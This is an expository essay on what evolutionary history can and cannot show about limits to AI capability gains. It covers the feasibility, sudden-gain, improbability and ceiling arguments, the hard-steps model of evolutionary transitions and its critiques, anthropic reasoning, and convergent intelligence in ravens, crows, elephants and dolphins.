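# What evolutionary history can and cannot tell us about limits to AI capability gains

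## Four arguments from evolution about AI, and what each assumes

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) treat the history of life as evidence about how far and how quickly machines can improve. People use this evidence because biological evolution is the only process that has produced minds like ours from nothing. They draw very different conclusions from it. Some infer that engineers can build human-level AI, others that a machine's abilities could jump with little warning, others that intelligence was a fluke, and others that minds cannot get much better than human ones.

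This borrowing irritates at least some biologists. Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (2026) complains about AI advocates who use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a crude and mangled way. The biology and the training method that people compare with it therefore need a clear explanation first.

Natural selection changes a population when some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. Parents pass on copies of their genes with occasional random errors, or mutations. Most mutations do nothing or do harm, but a few help their bearers survive or breed. Their young inherit the helpful mutation, so it becomes more common. In *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, the essayist Masley (2026) calls it almost tautological that better replicators end up more common. The process involves no foresight, and chance eliminates most helpful mutations while they are still rare. The AI theorist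 Yudkowsky (2013) gives the standard formulas in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A mutation that raises average reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the mutation has about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes about 875 generations.

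Gradient descent is the method that trains today's AI models. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, the network receives an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and outputs a guess, such as the next word. A formula turns the size of the mistake into a single number, the loss L. Calculus then gives, for every parameter at once, how much L would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L, and each parameter moves a small distance against its own slope:

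θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η for the step size. Training repeats this step over an enormous number of examples.

Natural selection and gradient descent both work by small local improvements. Biologists picture selection as a climb on a fitness landscape, where each point is a possible genome and its height is reproductive success. Gradient descent moves down a similar landscape, where height is error. Selection depends on random genetic changes that happen to help organisms reproduce, whereas gradient descent computes which way to move every parameter to reduce the error.

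### Ceiling, rate and cost

A capability gain is an increase in the range or difficulty of tasks that an AI system can do. A limit on such gains can mean a ceiling on capability, a maximum rate of improvement, or a constraint from the resources each improvement takes. Those resources are mostly computation for an AI company and generations of animals for evolution.

Yudkowsky describes a scenario called the "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers build an AI as good as the mathematician John von Neumann, but each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself then gains only about log(w), and reinvesting the gain adds very little. Better minds are still possible in this scenario, but progress stops because nobody can supply the computing power to build them. An outside observer could easily mistake this for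 a limit on how intelligent a mind can be.

### The four arguments

The feasibility argument is the most familiar. The roboticist Hans Moravec made it by way of flight, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and evolved minds ought to give us the same confidence about AI. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put it as a short deduction:

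1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Masley's essay is a current defence of the first premise. Masley argues that if evolution was unguided, it built every part of human thought from physical parts in small steps, so human thought has no non-physical ingredient that a machine would lack. This implies that the ceiling on AI capability is at least as high as a human mind. Premise 1 has no bearing on how quickly AI could reach that level or what resources it would take, so the "before long" claim, which Chalmers allows to mean within centuries, rests entirely on premise 2.

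Yudkowsky's argument for sudden gain starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Condensed, it runs:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share most of their architecture, and only a few hundred thousand generations of selection separate the two species.
2. Humans can nevertheless do vastly more.
3. So over that stretch, extra intelligence did not become steeply harder to produce.
4. An AI that improves its own design faces a similar curve of difficulty, but its own growing intelligence drives it along the curve, where our ancestors had only the steady pressure of selection.
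5. So an AI that is good enough at improving itself will gain capability very fast.

Yudkowsky concedes that selection on our ancestors' brains probably intensified as they came to compete more through intelligence. Some of the gap between the species may therefore reflect a great deal of selection, even if each improvement was no easier to achieve than before. This weakens any claim that improvements became easier, but it weakens premise 3 less, because that premise requires only that they did not become much harder.

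The improbability argument comes from the astrophysicist Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, and was originally about life on other planets:

1. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun's working life is about 10 billion. The two figures are surprisingly close.
2. Nothing connects the biology with the physics of stars, so the time that evolution would typically need is probably either far shorter than the Sun's life or far longer.
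3. If it were far shorter, we should have appeared much earlier.
4. If it were far longer, the few civilisations that did arise would still find that they had arisen in time, since nobody lives on the planets where it failed to happen.
5. So evolution would typically need far longer than a star allows, and civilisations are very rare.

Carter's conclusion is about how many planets and years evolution's blind search needs to produce intelligent life. It applies to AI only if whatever is improbable for evolution is also hard for engineers. Carter did not claim this, and it is not obviously true.

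The fourth argument, that human minds are close to the best attainable, usually appears as an assumption in the background. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended even the neighbouring idea of a fizzle seriously and at length. Spelled out, the ceiling argument would need something like this:

1. Selection favoured better thinking in our ancestors for millions of years.
2. Selection that continues for so long brings a trait close to the best attainable.
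3. What is best for selection working on brains is also best for engineers working on machines.
4. So AI cannot greatly surpass human minds.

Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human processing comes anywhere near the limits of physics. Yudkowsky points out that people do badly at some simple tasks. Most of us, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads, despite having brains with roughly 10^14 connections. Downes (2026) rejects premise 3 outright in *Our minds did not evolve for AI*, a short comment on an essay about human cognition, and says that evolutionary limitations hold back the human brain, not AI. Downes gives no argument for this, but there is one, and it depends on what evolution's successes and failures can prove.

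### What a success proves, and what a gap proves

If a blind process such as evolution has produced something, that thing is possible. If the process also did not need extreme luck, the amount of search it took is an upper bound on the amount needed. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, adds that people should need much less because they can search with theory and foresight, although the speedup may vary from one problem to another.

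Flight meets both conditions. Birds show that it is possible, and since bats and insects evolved it separately, it presumably didn't require extraordinary luck. Intelligence meets only the first condition so far. Any creature that asks how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve, however rare such planets are, so our existence cannot rule out luck.

Yudkowsky is not much troubled by this. He argues that even if selection needed 10^100 tries to get past some step, the problem cannot be very hard in an absolute sense, because selection is such a poor designer. But nobody could run 10^100 tries on a computer, so engineers would need a shortcut. The mere fact that evolution succeeded does not give them one, though its finished products might. Yudkowsky notes that if AI research got badly stuck on the way to the intelligence of a mouse, researchers could take real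 mice apart to see how they work, however unlikely it was that mice evolved.

What evolution never produced is weaker evidence. The absence of a thing is evidence that it is hard to make only if selection favoured it and could reach it through a series of intermediate forms that were each useful. The freely rotating wheel fails the second condition. Yudkowsky notes that one turns inside ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's energy carrier, and that it is extremely efficient. Hardly any others exist in nature. An animal would have to grow its wheel out of living tissue, and useful intermediate stages are rare. An engineer can plan the whole wheel and build it directly. Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. An engineer in 1900 who took the speed of the fastest bird as the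 limit for aircraft would have been badly wrong.

The ceiling argument has the same flaw, because it treats the absence of better brains as proof that they are impossible. It also assumes that selection favoured better brains, which may not be true. Shulman and Bostrom point out that extra intelligence often requires more energy or delays an animal's maturity, and that learning has little benefit where most animals die young. Selection can therefore lead to brains much less intelligent than evolution could have produced, because animals with more intelligent ones would leave fewer descendants. Energy is a major cost for data centres too, but they don't face slow maturity or early death.

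Elapsed time is a poor guide for a similar reason. Carter estimated how fast evolution could go under steady selection in one direction. A favoured change takes roughly ln(I)/s generations to spread, where I is the amount of information in the genome in bits and s is again the advantage. For humans ln(I) is about 20, so a change with a 1% advantage spreads in about 2,000 generations, or less than 100,000 years, and many such changes can spread at once. Carter concluded that evolution took many tens of thousands of times longer to produce humans than it would have under strong and steady selection towards us. The estimate is generous because it assumes that each change is favoured on its own, which is not true of all useful changes, as the example of the wheel shows. Still, it is a good reason not to treat 4 billion years as a measure of how hard intelligence is, since selection favoured other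 things for most of that time.

The logic has another gap that matters for sudden gain, because an upper bound on how hard a problem is for engineers does not establish which stages are hardest. Yudkowsky considers a case in which engineers take eighty years to match *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative, and another ninety to match us, although evolution covered the second stage far faster than the first. The bound permits this, because the early steps might be enormously easier for engineers than for selection and the later ones only slightly easier. Yudkowsky would be "astonished" if it happened, because no evidence suggests such a pattern and anyone who could really build an *erectus* brain would have most of a human one. This reply is fair for brains but less convincing for machines that reach a similar level by a quite different route, which Yudkowsky allows is how such a delay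 could happen.

### Two routes from biology to engineering

Shulman and Bostrom divide the feasibility argument into two versions, depending on whether engineers have to copy evolution's method. Both start from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that, if it did, this was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. Non-hard means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the opposite case, which they call Hard Intelligence, only one living planet in 10^1000 gets there. Both versions fail without the second premise, which rules out the possibility that human intelligence evolved by luck.

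From there the argument from problem difficulty continues:

- If human intelligence was non-hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before too long.

The first of these extends the argument from biology to AI. A popular version in the wiki of the forum LessWrong is that evolution is slow and erratic, so intelligent humans with a plan should produce intelligence much faster. Shulman and Bostrom are more careful, noting that confidence in human ingenuity has to come from somewhere other than evolution, and that anyone with enough of it does not need the evolutionary argument, since sufficiently clever engineers would also solve problems that are extremely difficult for blind search. The argument is therefore useful mainly to people who trust engineers to do somewhat better than selection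 but would not count on them to solve a problem of unknown difficulty.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies less on human ingenuity. A genetic algorithm is a program that copies candidate designs with random changes, scores them and keeps the best, much as selection does. The argument assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past. Shulman and Bostrom doubted this, because they estimated that even a century of steadily improving chips would not be enough for a straightforward rerun.

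Engineers could skip much of this work, however. They wouldn't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell or repeat the contest between immune systems and parasites, and they could score candidates directly on intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the premise could be anywhere from hopeless to nearly plausible. Engineers would also need computation to simulate an environment, whereas animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, although a much simpler world might be enough.

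Companies train today's leading models mostly by gradient descent, not by rerunning evolution, so the hardware premise does not apply and the case from evolution has to rest on problem difficulty. That makes its bridging premise a strong assumption, because selection and gradient descent search different spaces. Selection searches possible genomes, each of which is a recipe for growing a brain that then has to learn. Gradient descent searches the parameters of a network that somebody has already designed, and those parameters hold what the network has learned. There could be a smooth path through one space while the other is full of dead ends. The fossil record cannot show whether this is so, and the evidence has to come from machines.

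## Dates in the history of life: were the steps to intelligence improbable?

The feasibility argument works only if human intelligence was a likely product of evolution, and the improbability argument works only if it was a fluke. We can't rerun the history of life to find out which it was, but geologists have dated many of its main events. Simple probability theory predicts what pattern those dates should follow if some of the events were extremely unlikely.

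Our existence cannot rule out luck, because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to look at the evidence. This bias is called an observation selection effect. It means that the occurrence of a step on Earth is poor evidence about its odds, although the date of the step may be better evidence.

Carter's 1983 argument used one date, that of our own arrival. Carter compared the time evolution took to produce us with the period for which Earth is habitable. From this he inferred something nobody knows how to calculate, the average time evolution would need if a planet stayed habitable forever. He concluded that this average is far longer than the Sun can keep Earth habitable. That conclusion depends on ruling out a much shorter average, which Carter did because it was "hard to think of any particular reason" why we should then have arrived so late.

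Geologists can think of several reasons for a long delay. Their objection is easier to assess if we first understand the model behind Carter's conclusion.

### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

Carter supposed that the path to humans included a few hard steps, which are innovations needed for human existence that each have an expected waiting time longer than the period in which Earth is habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares this to throwing dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but they count as a hard step if there is time for only a dozen.

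The hardest step in the history of life did not necessarily take the longest. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) illustrates this with an example about locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a fixed order by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the two easiest locks take an average of 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, close to their usual times. The 1-hour lock takes an average of 0.20 hours, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take 0.24 hours, and 0.24 hours are left at the end.

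An attempt lasts only an hour, so the 100-hour lock cannot take long in a successful one. The person almost never opens it. When it does open in time, it opens by luck and could have opened at almost any moment. The same is true of the 10-hour lock, so someone who saw only the successful attempts could not tell which lock was harder.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order, and that step i has a small constant chance λᵢ per year of happening once the step before it is complete. The chance that all n are complete by time t is approximately

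P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The chance therefore grows as t to the power n. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 16 times the chance of producing intelligence, which is why successes tend to come late.

The difficulty of the steps appears only in the λs, which multiply the whole expression by the same amount at every t. If we look only at planets where every step happened within the habitable period T, the λs cancel. The dates of the steps then behave like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T and read from left to right. On average, n darts cut a line into n + 1 equal pieces, so the expected time of step m is

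E(tₘ) = m × T / (n + 1)

One of the equal pieces lies between the last dart and the end of the line, so the time Earth has left is an estimate of the typical gap between hard steps.

The same model was first used in 1953 to describe the appearance of cancer, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A tumour starts when one cell has collected enough mutations, typically six or seven. Each would take far longer than a human lifetime to appear in any particular cell, but a body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. The power law that the model predicts fits the ages at which they do. So the model works for cancer, where we can check it against many cells and many patients, but we have only one planet to check it against for the evolution of intelligence.

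### How many steps fit the dates

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, puts the arrival of humans at about 0.8 of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years. If humans are the last of the n steps, then

n / (n + 1) = 0.8, so n = 4

In 1983 Carter used a habitable period of 10 billion years and got only one or two steps. Climate modellers have since concluded that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life in roughly 1 billion years, not 5. With less time left, the typical gap between steps is shorter, so more of them fit into the past. Carter therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with a best fit of five if life began on Earth or six if it began on Mars.

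These estimates are rough, because a few randomly timed steps are rarely evenly spaced. Hanson and colleagues estimated 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years that remain, but 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. The model also assumes that steps are permanent, although an asteroid could wipe out the only organisms that had taken one.

The upper limit on the number of hard steps is firmer. The chance that n hard steps all finish in the first 80% of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom cite from earlier work by Hanson. For 100 steps it is about two in ten billion. Our ancestors may have got through a few hard steps, but not hundreds, because we would then expect to have arrived with almost none of the available time left.

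Watson also changed the model to include waiting periods. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen appeared roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. More than a billion years then separated the first eukaryotes, the complex cells of which all animals and plants consist, from the upheavals that led to large animals. If the next step is impossible during such periods, and they add up to Δ, then only T − Δ is left for trial and error. The expected date of the last step becomes

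E(tₙ) = Δ + n(T − Δ) / (n + 1) = (nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

With T = 5.7 billion years, Δ = 1.5 billion years and humans again appearing at 0.8T, n falls from 4 to about 2.7. Watson interprets this as two or three steps, including the emergence of humans. The count therefore depends on how much of Earth's history was spent waiting for improbable steps, which is a geological question.

### How improbable the steps were

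Because the λs cancel, counting the steps cannot tell us how improbable they were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate how long each would be expected to take.

They used a Bayesian method, starting with a spread of probabilities over the possible answers, called the prior, and updating it on the evidence. Their prior treated every order of magnitude of the expected waiting time as equally likely, from a few minutes, the time in which fast bacteria divide, to 10¹⁹ years. In their main four-step version, life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion and human intelligence at about the present, within a habitable period of 5.2 billion years.

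To correct for the selection effect, they divided the probability of seeing these dates by the probability that all four steps would finish in time. An expected wait of a trillion years fits the dates very badly before this correction. After it, the fit levels off at n!/Tⁿ as the expected waits grow, where n is the number of steps and T is the time available, so the dates can rule out very fast steps but not very slow ones.

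The prior gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of completing all four steps. The update reduced this to 0.03%. The probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴, so low that we are quite possibly alone in the observable universe, rose from 29% to 89%.

The dates provide the evidence against fast steps, but the astronomical odds depend much more on the prior, since the dates fit an expected wait of a trillion years and one of 10¹⁹ years about equally well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate which priors would reverse the result. To get even odds that an Earth-like planet has a better than 10% chance of producing intelligence, the prior would have to rule out expected waits above about 4 billion years for each of the four steps. The researchers consider such limits unrealistic. They argue that if a step needs multiple separate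 features to be right all at once, each extra feature doubles the expected wait, so 100 features would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

That argument depends on the assumption that the features had to come together by chance. The paper gives the example of protein folding. Proteins are chains of molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. A chain of 300 units has over 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, and a random search through them would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins mostly fold within seconds, because evolution has selected chains whose energy falls as they approach the right shape. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that before life began, there was no selection to make a search easier in this way. This is a fair point about the origin of life, but it is weaker for every later step, because selection was already operating by then.

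Some discoveries would shift the conclusion without any argument about priors. Finding a second, independent origin of life would show that this step was not extremely improbable, and so would evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable. But even if eukaryotes turned out to be 3 billion years old, the expected wait for them to evolve could still be over a trillion years.

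### The case against hard steps

The most thorough challenge to the model is *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025). They compared eight published lists of possible hard steps and took the five most popular: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, the multicellular animal and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

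Mills and colleagues acknowledge this as a success for the model, but it is less impressive than it looks because researchers have used spacing as one of the criteria for choosing candidate steps. Watson, for example, requires them to be well spread through Earth's history. A list chosen that way will look evenly spaced whether or not the steps were improbable.

Several researchers have taken their candidate hard steps from the major transitions in evolution. A major transition is a change in which formerly independent units come to reproduce only as parts of a larger one, though the original definition also included changes in how information is stored and passed on. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to use these transitions as a list of hard steps. A hard step has to be both improbable and necessary for humans, and the definition of a major transition requires neither. For example,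 naked mole-rat colonies are the product of a major transition that our ancestors never went through. Conversely, humans could not exist without oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which is not a major transition on the modern definition.

The main reason to think the five candidate steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three other possible explanations for this.

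Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Plants and algae owe their ability to photosynthesise to a bacterium that an ancestor took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had gained the ability in much the same way from a different bacterium, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Three species are known in its photosynthetic group, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, no palaeontologist would have recognised their fossils as a second case.

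The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from following by occupying the available habitats first. Ecologists call this a priority effect. Or it may destroy the conditions that made the step possible, which the paper calls "pulling up the ladder". For example, life probably began when the air had no oxygen. Later organisms added oxygen to the air, so life could not easily begin that way again.

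A step that happened only once was therefore not necessarily improbable. Mills and colleagues explain why the steps came so late by a series of environmental windows, in which each innovation became possible only after Earth's surface had changed enough.

| Candidate step | Why it might look unique without being improbable | What it may have had to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Ten or more origins could have left one surviving lineage | Liquid oceans and an end to sterilising impacts |
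| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | The first lineage may have outcompeted beginners | Cooler seas, or more land and fresh water |
| Eukaryotic cell | Similar mergers of simple cells may have died out | Oxygen at 0.001–0.4% of today's level |
| Multicellular animals | Early animals may have left no room for rivals | More oxygen, though the threshold is in dispute |
| *Homo sapiens* | Related species may have had similar abilities before dying out | Oxygen at 53–59% of today's level |

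The evidence is best for oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it has reliably held enough for people to live permanently only for about the last 400 million years. By that measure, Earth has suited humans for about the last 9% of its history. Open fires need even more oxygen, at least 88% of today's level. If the oxygen figures are even roughly right, Carter was wrong to treat Earth's whole history as time in which we might have appeared.

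Mills and colleagues' alternative requires the environmental changes to have been likely, because an improbable rise in oxygen would itself be a geological hard step. They argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen was bound to accumulate given enough time. That argument leaves a gap, because it assumes that photosynthesis was easy to evolve. They say they have not disproved the hard-steps model, only shown that a testable alternative exists.

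Carter had already answered a version of the oxygen objection in 2007. By his reckoning, if the rise of oxygen resulted from one of the hard steps, the wait for it counts as part of the time those steps took, and the original calculation stands. If the cause was purely external, the available window shrinks to about 2 billion years, of which we have used half, and the formula still gives one hard step.

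Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the same worry by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen had risen, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. Fast rates became more plausible, as expected, but over 60% of the probability still went to rates that give intelligence less than one chance in 10¹². Two steps that followed quickly once conditions allowed are hardly strong evidence of extremely low odds, so the conclusion again depends heavily on a prior with a very long tail.

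### Watson's defence, and a test

Watson accepts that the waits were long but not that they explain everything, and judges the five candidates separately. Watson thinks the origin of life may have been easy, and rules out complex multicellular life because it evolved several times. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis remains a good candidate. It couples two light-harvesting systems to a unique catalyst that splits water, and only one group of bacteria evolved it. All photosynthetic algae and plants acquired the ability from that group. Watson thinks the evolution of eukaryotes was probably a hard step too, but is less sure because they appeared fairly soon after the rise of oxygen.

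The strongest part of the defence is that Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological animal could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. Oxygen may explain the absence of humans 2 billion years ago, but not 300 million years ago. But a wait of a few hundred million years does not make a step hard in Carter's sense. An innovation that takes 300 million years on average would fit the record just as well, and most planets like Earth would have time for it.

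Astronomers may be able to settle part of the dispute. Old Earth-like planets with life should commonly have oxygen in their atmospheres if there are no hard steps, but almost none should if photosynthesis was a hard step. Some lifeless chemical processes also release oxygen, so Watson would want to see methane as well, because the two gases do not last together unless something keeps replenishing them. Finding several such planets would rule out photosynthesis, the best candidate for a hard step in the distant past. Astronomers would still need to find signs of technology itself to learn whether animals with technology are common.

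For now, the dates fit both accounts. They are evidence against hundreds of hard steps and against intelligence arising quickly wherever there is life. Between those extremes, a reader's conclusion depends mostly on how much of the delay they attribute to geology and how long a wait they were willing to consider beforehand.

### What we can infer from being here

It also depends on a dispute in philosophy. The calculations so far treat our existence as uninformative, which some philosophers think is wrong. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story about a coin toss.

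God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads?

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist, or from some relevant class of them. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

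Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you look at the room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely. The number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and you end at 50% for heads.

The rooms in the example correspond to planets. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most living planets produce intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under the self-sampling assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the relevant class, our existence doesn't favor either universe, because every member of the class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Carter's argument then survives, and we have to look to the dates for evidence. Traits outside our own ancestry also become useful evidence, because the selection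 effect does not guarantee that we would find them.

The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the universe where intelligence is easy by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that universe contains that many times more observers like us. Evidence of a trillion trillion to one against it would make no practical difference. But the assumption seems to favour intermediate difficulty, where intelligence typically takes several billion years and arises on a fair share of planets. If intelligence usually appeared early, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added the assumption to their model, it eliminated the extremely slow rates and reversed their conclusion.

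The assumption has consequences that are hard to accept. It requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us to become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that it would be hard to refute a theory on which every planet has an absurd number of copies on "other planes", since the extra observers would outweigh any initial implausibility. Anyone who accepts these consequences can dismiss Carter's argument without examining the fossil record, but everyone else still has to weigh the disputes about oxygen and uniqueness.

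### From hard steps to hard engineering

If Carter was right that a few of the steps leading to humans were extremely improbable, their relevance to AI depends on which steps they were and why they were improbable.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since. If human intelligence was the last of four hard steps, the other three happened at random times in the 4.56 billion years before it. The chance that any of them happened in the final 6 million years is about 0.4%. So the path from an ape's mind to a human one probably did not need several very improbable events.

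This limits the number of hard steps but not the difficulty of any one of them. A single step in that period could have odds of one in a thousand or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and its date would look the same. There may also have been no hard steps in that period, only ordinary selection. The dates are compatible with both an easy last stage and a nearly impossible one, so people are wrong to cite the short time since the chimpanzee split as proof that the last stage was easy.

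The earlier steps matter less to engineers. Nobody building an AI has to wait a billion years for oxygen to accumulate or for continents to break up. If Mills and colleagues are right that such waits account for our late arrival, then our lateness is no evidence that minds are hard to design. That would remove Carter's reason for thinking that minds evolved by luck, though it would not prove that they are easy to design. Even if photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell were hard steps, they solved problems of energy and cell structure that engineers can bypass with a power supply.

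Of the candidate improbable steps, the transition to human intelligence bears most directly on AI, but a rare accident in evolution may or may not correspond to a hard design problem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues discuss the theory that human language depends on an operation called merge, which combines two items into a set and can be repeated to build sentences within sentences. They suggest that merge might have required a particular combination of gene variants, none of which was useful alone. If so, natural selection could not have favored the variants one at a time, and the combination might have taken almost forever to evolve. Yet a programmer can write an operation that combines two items into a set in one line of code, so the improbable part would be getting it into a brain by mutation.

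Engineers would be much worse off with a different kind of accident, in which very few designs for a general intelligence work and no partial version of them is useful. An engineer without the right theory would then face much the same search as evolution did. Even then, engineers could study the intelligence that evolution produced, as with Yudkowsky's mice, and they already train language models on text that humans wrote.

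The dates also cannot reveal one kind of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with life, but that nearly all are of a type that can never develop into a human-level mind. Whichever type appears first takes over the available habitats and keeps better ones out. On the rare planet that started with the right type, the record would contain no suspicious delay. Engineers could get stuck on an unpromising design in the same way, although they can abandon it more easily than a lineage of animals can. To find out whether our ancestors were lucky in this respect, one would have to look at animals whose brains evolved separately from ours.

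## Intelligence that evolved more than once

Animals whose brains evolved separately from ours can help show how lucky our ancestors were to evolve intelligence. The observation selection effect doesn't apply to these animals, because we would exist whether or not crows and octopuses had become intelligent.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which lets bats find their way by listening for echoes. Take two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. On one, echolocation exists on every planet that has observers and resembles ours in the relevant ways. On the other, it exists on only 1% of them. We then find bats. Under the self-sampling assumption, the odds in favour of common echolocation become

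(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 100

so its probability rises from 50% to about 99%. A trait that observers need, such as a nervous system, would not move the odds at all, because we were certain to find it on either hypothesis.

The hundredfold update is justified only if we choose the trait before checking which animals have it. Animals have thousands of odd abilities, and if we pick one already known on Earth, we are certain to find it here, even if it is very rare elsewhere. Intelligence meets this condition reasonably well. We ask about it because humans have it, and that did not guarantee that crows would too.

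### Clever animals on distant branches

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. Birds are the best-studied example of convergent evolution in intelligence. Their last common ancestor with us was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago.

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a set of primate tests for ravens, which point with their beaks. They tested eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, though one bird stopped cooperating partway through. The tasks included keeping track of hidden food as the experimenter moved the containers, comparing quantities, following a person's gaze and copying a solution the raven had just watched. By four months, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans with quantities, social learning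 and reading intentions. They were slightly worse at causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse at the spatial tasks.

The spatial result is strange for a species that hides food and finds it again, so those tasks may partly have measured how well the birds followed a human's hands. Eight ravens is also a small sample, and the people who tested them had raised them. Still, other experiments support the same conclusion. A crow called Betty, one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

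Birds manage this with small brains because they pack their neurons densely. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, according to *Bird brains*. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compared neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body size, and the two groups reached that level independently. The goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has about twice as many neurons as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile.

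Kverková and colleagues found only four major jumps in neuron numbers in over 300 million years: in the first birds, the first mammals, the group of land birds that includes parrots and songbirds, and the monkeys and apes. This is evidence of convergence, but four jumps in that time is not many. They suggest that energy was the obstacle. Neurons use a lot of it even at rest, and a cold-blooded animal that survives by saving energy cannot support many. Warm-blooded animals already use so much energy that extra neurons increase the total by a smaller proportion. If that is right, the jumps were rare more because brains need so much energy than because they are difficult to design.

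Among mammals, elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection. A review that Shulman and Bostrom cite puts them on a level with the non-human great apes. Reiss and Marino (2001) reported that two captive bottlenose dolphins used a mirror to inspect marks on their own bodies. These cases are less independent of our own evolution than those of the birds, because our last common ancestor with elephants or dolphins lived only about 100 million years ago and was already a mammal with a neocortex.

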